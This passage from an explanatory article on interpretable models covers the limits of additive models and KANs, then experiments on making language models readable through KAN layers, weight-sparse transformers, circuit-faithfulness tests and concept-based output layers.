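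A doctor could misunderstand even such a simple rule. For patients with a liver disease, the program flagged bilirubin levels of at least 5.94, although the normal range ends at 1.2. The cutoff was chosen to identify a group with a clearly raised rate of advanced disease, not the point where risk begins to rise. Zhao and Welsch warn that their cutoffs are not diagnostic thresholds.

Using fewer inputs can also hide effects. In the reoffending data, the EBM variant that concentrates on the most useful inputs had a loss 0.5% higher than the standard EBM's overall, but 6% higher for Asian defendants. The 6% figure is uncertain because there were only 31 Asian defendants. In the income data, the variant's loss was 5% higher overall and 19% higher for the smallest racial group, which had 271 people.

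A penalty on concurvity addresses correlated inputs by discouraging curves whose values rise and fall together across the training examples. If two inputs are identical, the penalized model uses only one of them. The plot is tidier, but Zhang and colleagues point out that the choice between the two inputs is arbitrary. The penalty also measures only linear correlation. In one of their simulations, the curves became less correlated as the penalty grew but still depended on each other nonlinearly.

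### Confidence bands and expert editing

A confidence band shows how much a curve could change with another sample. In the example with two laboratory values, a 95% interval around an estimated slope of 0.3 would run from about −0.15 to 0.75. Because this interval includes zero, the doctor would have reason not to rely on the slope's direction. *ParamBoost* draws such bands around its constrained curves.

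Bands don't show errors that the model makes on every sample. A spline too stiff to follow the drop at 332 would miss it each time, so its band could be narrow and wrong. An analyst who refits a KAN on many resampled data sets must match the signs of the curves before averaging them, because if half the fits are mirror images of the others, the average is a flat line.

Experts can also edit the curves, which is hard to do with an MLP's weights. A doctor who knows that 332 stands for "not measured" can remove the dip there or, better, ask for a separate column that records whether the measurement was taken. Editing can correct faults in the data only if the expert recognises them. The dips near 175 and 225 look like effects of treatment, but the plot doesn't show whether they are or whether they come from the program's tendency to draw jumps.

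Correlated inputs also complicate editing. If the analyst deletes one of two correlated laboratory values and refits the model, the other takes over most of its effect. Without refitting, the remaining curve is still the one fitted alongside the deleted value, and the predictions may become worse.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that domain experts have to choose the inputs, and suggest showing them several equally accurate models instead of one. The doctor could then see which features of a curve all the models share, but would have several times as many plots to read. The bike-rental study had 92 models to choose from, and most of its participants' insights only described the plots of one model.

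## Experiments on language models

An additive model is easiest to interpret when each input means something by itself. A doctor can learn something from a blood pressure of 150 even without the other measurements, but most words mean little without the words around them. Language models also learn from far more data than any hospital has. On a small dataset, an interpretable model can predict better because it has fewer ways to fit noise. With billions of words that advantage mostly disappears, so experiments on language models mainly measure how much predictive accuracy is lost by making a model interpretable.

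### Why adding up words fails

Language models predict the next token, a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. An additive model would let each earlier token raise or lower the score of every possible next token, and add up the effects. Suppose a Python program stores a set in one variable and text in another, and a later line extends one of them. Python uses `.add` to extend a set and `+=` to extend text, so the correct continuations are:

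| | Line names `a` | Line names `b` |
|---|---|---|
| `a` holds the set | `.add` | `+=` |
| `b` holds the set | `+=` | `.add` |

An additive model can't get all four right, because its scores must add up to the same total on both diagonals. The same constraint keeps it from representing the product of two inputs. Adding pair terms would fix this example, but even a small vocabulary of 8,192 tokens has about 34 million pairs, ignoring word order.

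In *Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks for Small Language Models*, Alves and Vicente give a rough idea of how much context matters, using 60,000 short chats written in the character of a fish. A model based only on how common each token is had a perplexity of 246, equivalent to choosing among 246 equally likely tokens. A model that used the previous token had a perplexity of 35, and small transformers reached about 1.3.

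A transformer represents each token by a vector of numbers and alternates two kinds of layer. Attention layers copy information between tokens' vectors, and the tokens determine which information is copied and where. Feed-forward layers, normally MLPs, process each vector separately. Since attention combines information across tokens, one can try to make the feed-forward layers interpretable without making the whole model additive.

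### An audit of 884,736 curves

Alves and Vicente replaced the MLPs in a six-layer transformer with KAN layers that had a learned curve on every connection. Each vector had 384 numbers, so each layer had 384 × 384 = 147,456 curves. The whole model had about 10 million parameters and 884,736 curves, and a program reconstructed every curve.

Only 0.4% of the curves were inactive. For 88% of all the curves, the nonlinear part was more than a tenth of the curve's size. The program also compared the 50 most active curves in each layer with six standard forms, such as a cubic polynomial and an S-shaped curve. For 93% of these 300 curves, at least one of the forms fitted with an $R^2$ above 0.99.

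That result depended on a very coarse grid. Each spline had only two intervals, so every curve was two cubic pieces plus a multiple of the SiLU, and unsurprisingly a single cubic often fitted. Even in an untrained network with random coefficients, about 63% of the selected curves matched a standard form. Training therefore made the curves simpler, but many were already simple before training. Alves and Vicente then trained the same model with finer grids.

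| Intervals per curve | Validation loss | Variation explained by four basic shapes | Active curves that match a standard form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.288 | 99.9% | 97% |
| 5 | 0.312 | 91% | 19% |
| 10 | 0.371 | 75% | 13% |
| 20 | 3.02 | 62% | 1% |

They call the first three losses comparable, but the finer grids did worse. The difference of 0.083 between two and ten intervals is about seven times the difference between the coarse KAN and a standard MLP. The coarsest grid gave both the simplest curves and the best predictions. This may have more to do with training than with splines, since the KAN with 20 intervals had not converged after 16,000 steps.

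A simple curve is also less informative here than in a hospital's model, because its horizontal axis is one of 384 internal numbers to which nobody has assigned a meaning. Looking at every curve for one second would take more than ten days, and the reader would still not know which words raise or lower a given number.

The audit did identify curves the model could do without. Deleting the least active 30% raised the loss by 0.008, compared with about 0.2 for a random 30%. But MLPs tolerate similar pruning, since removing the least active 30% of their neurons raised the loss by 0.011.

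### No consistent gain over MLPs

To test whether KANs make better language models, Alves and Vicente trained networks of 13.8 million parameters on BabyLM, a standard collection of about ten million words, including a lot of speech addressed to children. They trained each of the four main designs ten times. BLiMP tests grammar by checking whether a model assigns a higher probability to a correct sentence than to an almost identical incorrect one, and EWoK tests basic knowledge of the world in a similar way. Guessing would score 50% on all three tests in the table.

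| Feed-forward layer | Validation loss | BLiMP | BLiMP supplement | EWoK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated MLP (SwiGLU) | 3.770 | 63.0% | 54.1% | 50.2% |
| KAN with Chebyshev polynomials | 3.781 | 62.8% | 54.0% | 49.7% |
| KAN with ratios of polynomials | 3.800 | 63.1% | 54.0% | 50.4% |
| Standard MLP | 3.820 | 62.4% | 54.4% | 49.8% |

Both KANs had a lower loss than the standard MLP, but neither beat the gated MLP, which many large language models use. No design was consistently ahead on the tests. The KAN with ratios of polynomials beat the standard MLP by 0.7 points on BLiMP, a statistically significant difference, but the standard MLP did better on the supplement. EWoK was too hard for all the models.

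The two KANs in the table are also much less readable than the one in the audit. They keep the MLP's weight matrices and only replace its fixed nonlinear function with learned curves, which groups of units share. The spline KAN, which has a separate curve on every connection, scored about 59% on a shorter version of BLiMP, compared with about 63% for the four designs in the table. Part of this gap may be due to size, because the spline KAN lacks the MLP's wide middle layer and so has fewer parameters. On the fish chats, it took nearly twice as long as the MLP both to train and to generate text.

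KAN-style networks also did worse than standard ones at larger sizes. With about 125 million parameters, a network with a tiny MLP instead of a spline on every connection reached a perplexity of 21.0 on Wikipedia text, compared with 16.6 for a standard transformer. At 286 million parameters, Alves and Vicente compared KANs based on ratios of polynomials with a gated MLP on web text. The better KAN needed 0.890 bits to encode each byte of new text, and the MLP needed 0.846. On CORE, a combined score from many tests, the KAN scored 0.128 and the MLP 0.154. The KAN also trained more slowly, processing 290,000 tokens per second against the MLP's 508,000. With twice as many training steps and gentler settings, the KAN reached 0.862 bits per byte, still worse than the MLP's earlier result. Each of these large comparisons used one training run per design.

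The experiments count against the general claim that putting curves on connections makes any network more accurate, but they don't show that splines are a poor choice for a table of 100 patients. The case for splines on small tables is that risk changes smoothly with a measurement such as age, so a few coefficients are enough. Inside a transformer, the surrounding layers learn the inputs to each curve and can adapt them to whatever nonlinear function comes next, so assuming smoothness may help very little.

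### Transformers with almost no connections

In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Barez, Wu and colleagues list KANs among the methods for building interpretability into a network. They also list removing most of the network's weights. The idea is that a person can trace what a neuron does if it has only a few connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues used this method on spline-free transformers trained on Python code in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025).

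After each training step, the program keeps the largest weights in every matrix and sets the rest to zero. It starts by keeping all the weights and gradually lowers the number it keeps, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The program also sets about three quarters of the activations (the numbers that pass between parts of the network) to zero.

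To measure readability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a separate program searched for the smallest circuit, or part of the network, that still gave the right answer with a typical probability of about 86% when everything outside the circuit was frozen at its average value. Circuits in the sparse models had roughly one sixteenth as many connections as circuits in dense models with the same loss on Python code.

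The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines the closing mark. The head multiplies its attention weights by the values it copies, and an additive model can't represent that product.

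Another circuit determines whether the model closes one list or two nested ones. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, so Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and cause the model to omit the second closing bracket. The model made this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting behavior on new inputs is better evidence of understanding a circuit than producing a small diagram of it.

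In a model of fixed total size, removing more weights made the circuits smaller but raised the loss. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights reduced both circuit size and loss, because training could choose among more possible connections. Longer training also lowered the loss, but it tended to enlarge the circuits.

So a developer can recover the lost accuracy with a larger model, but Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as dense models of the same ability. They have not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect the method to produce a readable model that competes with the best. They hope instead to use sparse models to study dense ones.

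### Do the small circuits describe the model?

In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the experiment with models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two tasks, but on a third the advantage was smaller and less consistent. Drori then searched for a circuit that should not exist, one that continues a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found one with about 30 nodes and more than 95% accuracy, compared with about ten nodes for the sensible task of choosing between "he" and "she". The search can therefore assemble a circuit for a task the model never learned.

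The search for circuits can also find the wrong explanation for something the model does well. In sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged…", the next word should be "him", to match the first name. Drori ran the search only on sentences with one man and one woman, where a circuit can also succeed by using the second name and choosing the opposite pronoun. On sentences with two men or two women, the full model was right 81% of the time, but many of the circuits were almost always wrong. Those circuits had given the right answers during the search by a different method from the model's.

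Drori attributes this to the search rather than to sparse training. The test was also harsher in one respect, because it set the rest of the network to zero instead of to its average. This gave smaller circuits, but possibly less faithful ones. Still, the 16-fold figure measures how small a circuit the search can find, not quite how simply the model works.

### Reading one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked when each weight matters, rather than choosing tasks to study. Their program removes one weight and records where the model's predictions change. A language model then writes a short rule describing those places, such as "the current token is `import` or `from`". To test the rule, the program restores the weight only where the rule applies. The rule passes if this recovers at least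 75% of the lost performance and restoring the weight everywhere else recovers at most 25%. Rules that apply to more than half of all tokens don't count.

The last column shows the share of nonzero weights whose rules also held up reliably across ten new samples of text.

| Model | Rule works on the original text | Rule works reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (Gao and colleagues) | 37% | 15% |
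| Sparse, simple stories (Drori) | 21% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories (Drori) | 13% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12% | 0.4% |

The two models trained on simple stories give the fairest comparison, because they share an architecture and training data. Sparsity raised the share of nonzero weights with a reliable rule about sixfold, but nine in ten nonzero weights in the sparse model still had none. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim conclude that the great majority of parameters in sparse models have an explanation, but that majority includes the 98% or 99% of weights that are zero and do nothing.

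Some weights may have a clear role that the rules can't express. Most rules look at one token or its neighbour, and none could track, for example, whether a string is still open. The rules also describe when a weight matters, but not what it does. The percentages change with the language model that writes the rules, by up to 30 points on the less strict tests, although the order of the four models stayed the same.

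### Cheaper ways to build in readability

Other designs from 2026 restrict only part of the network and cost less.

Kerce and Fox (2026), in *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, keep the output of attention separate from that of the feed-forward layers and limit how attention heads exchange information. In a model with 29 million parameters, fully independent heads raised the loss by 8%, while the limited exchange they recommend raised it by 2.5%. If loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, offsetting the 2.5% increase takes about 1.6 times as much compute, and offsetting the 8% increase takes about 4.7 times as much. Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Transformer*, replace attention with learned vectors that come to represent concepts such as "woman", and report that their model scales well.

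Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, rewrite the input to each MLP as a sum of a few directions from a very large fixed list. The MLP receives nothing else, so any feature it uses must appear in the sum. At 1.3 billion parameters, their model needed 20 billion tokens to reach the loss that an ordinary transformer reached with 3 billion, and each token took 1.2 times as long. Training therefore took about eight times as much compute, the low end of their estimate of 8 to 14 times. Editing these features changed the model's answers more efficiently than editing features found after training by a separate network. But automatic descriptions of the features were less accurate, scoring 0.80 against 0.86 and 0.89 for features from two such networks.

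The design closest to an additive model is also the largest. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, present Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from the company Guide Labs. Just before the output, it splits its internal vector into a part built from about 33,000 named concepts, a part built from unnamed concepts that it learned by itself, and a remainder. The score of each possible token $y$ is then exactly a sum:

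$$\text{score}(y)=w_y\cdot c+w_y\cdot u+w_y\cdot r$$

Here $c$, $u$ and $r$ are the named concepts, the unnamed concepts and the remainder, and $w_y$ holds the output weights for token $y$. The first term splits into one contribution per named concept, so a user can see which concepts raised a token's score and strengthen or weaken them.

Steerling-8B's average benchmark score was within about 10% of those of open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing. This doesn't isolate the effect of the concept layer, because the models differ in many other ways. A better test compared smaller models with and without the layer, over a thousandfold range of computing. Madsen and colleagues found a small, fixed difference in the exponents that relate loss to computing, and concluded that the layer doesn't hurt performance more at larger scales. A fixed difference in exponents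 means that the ratio of the two losses changes with computing, though with exponents of 0.050 and 0.048 it would change by about 1.4% over that range, too little to matter much.

They also found that larger models scored better on four measures of interpretability. Three of these closely follow goals the models were trained to meet, so we should expect some improvement with size. One of the three, the share of a prediction that comes from concepts, counts unnamed concepts as well as named ones. Only the last step is additive, so a user can see that a medical concept raised the score of the word "dose", but nobody can read the billions of weights in the transformer that identified the text as being about medicine.
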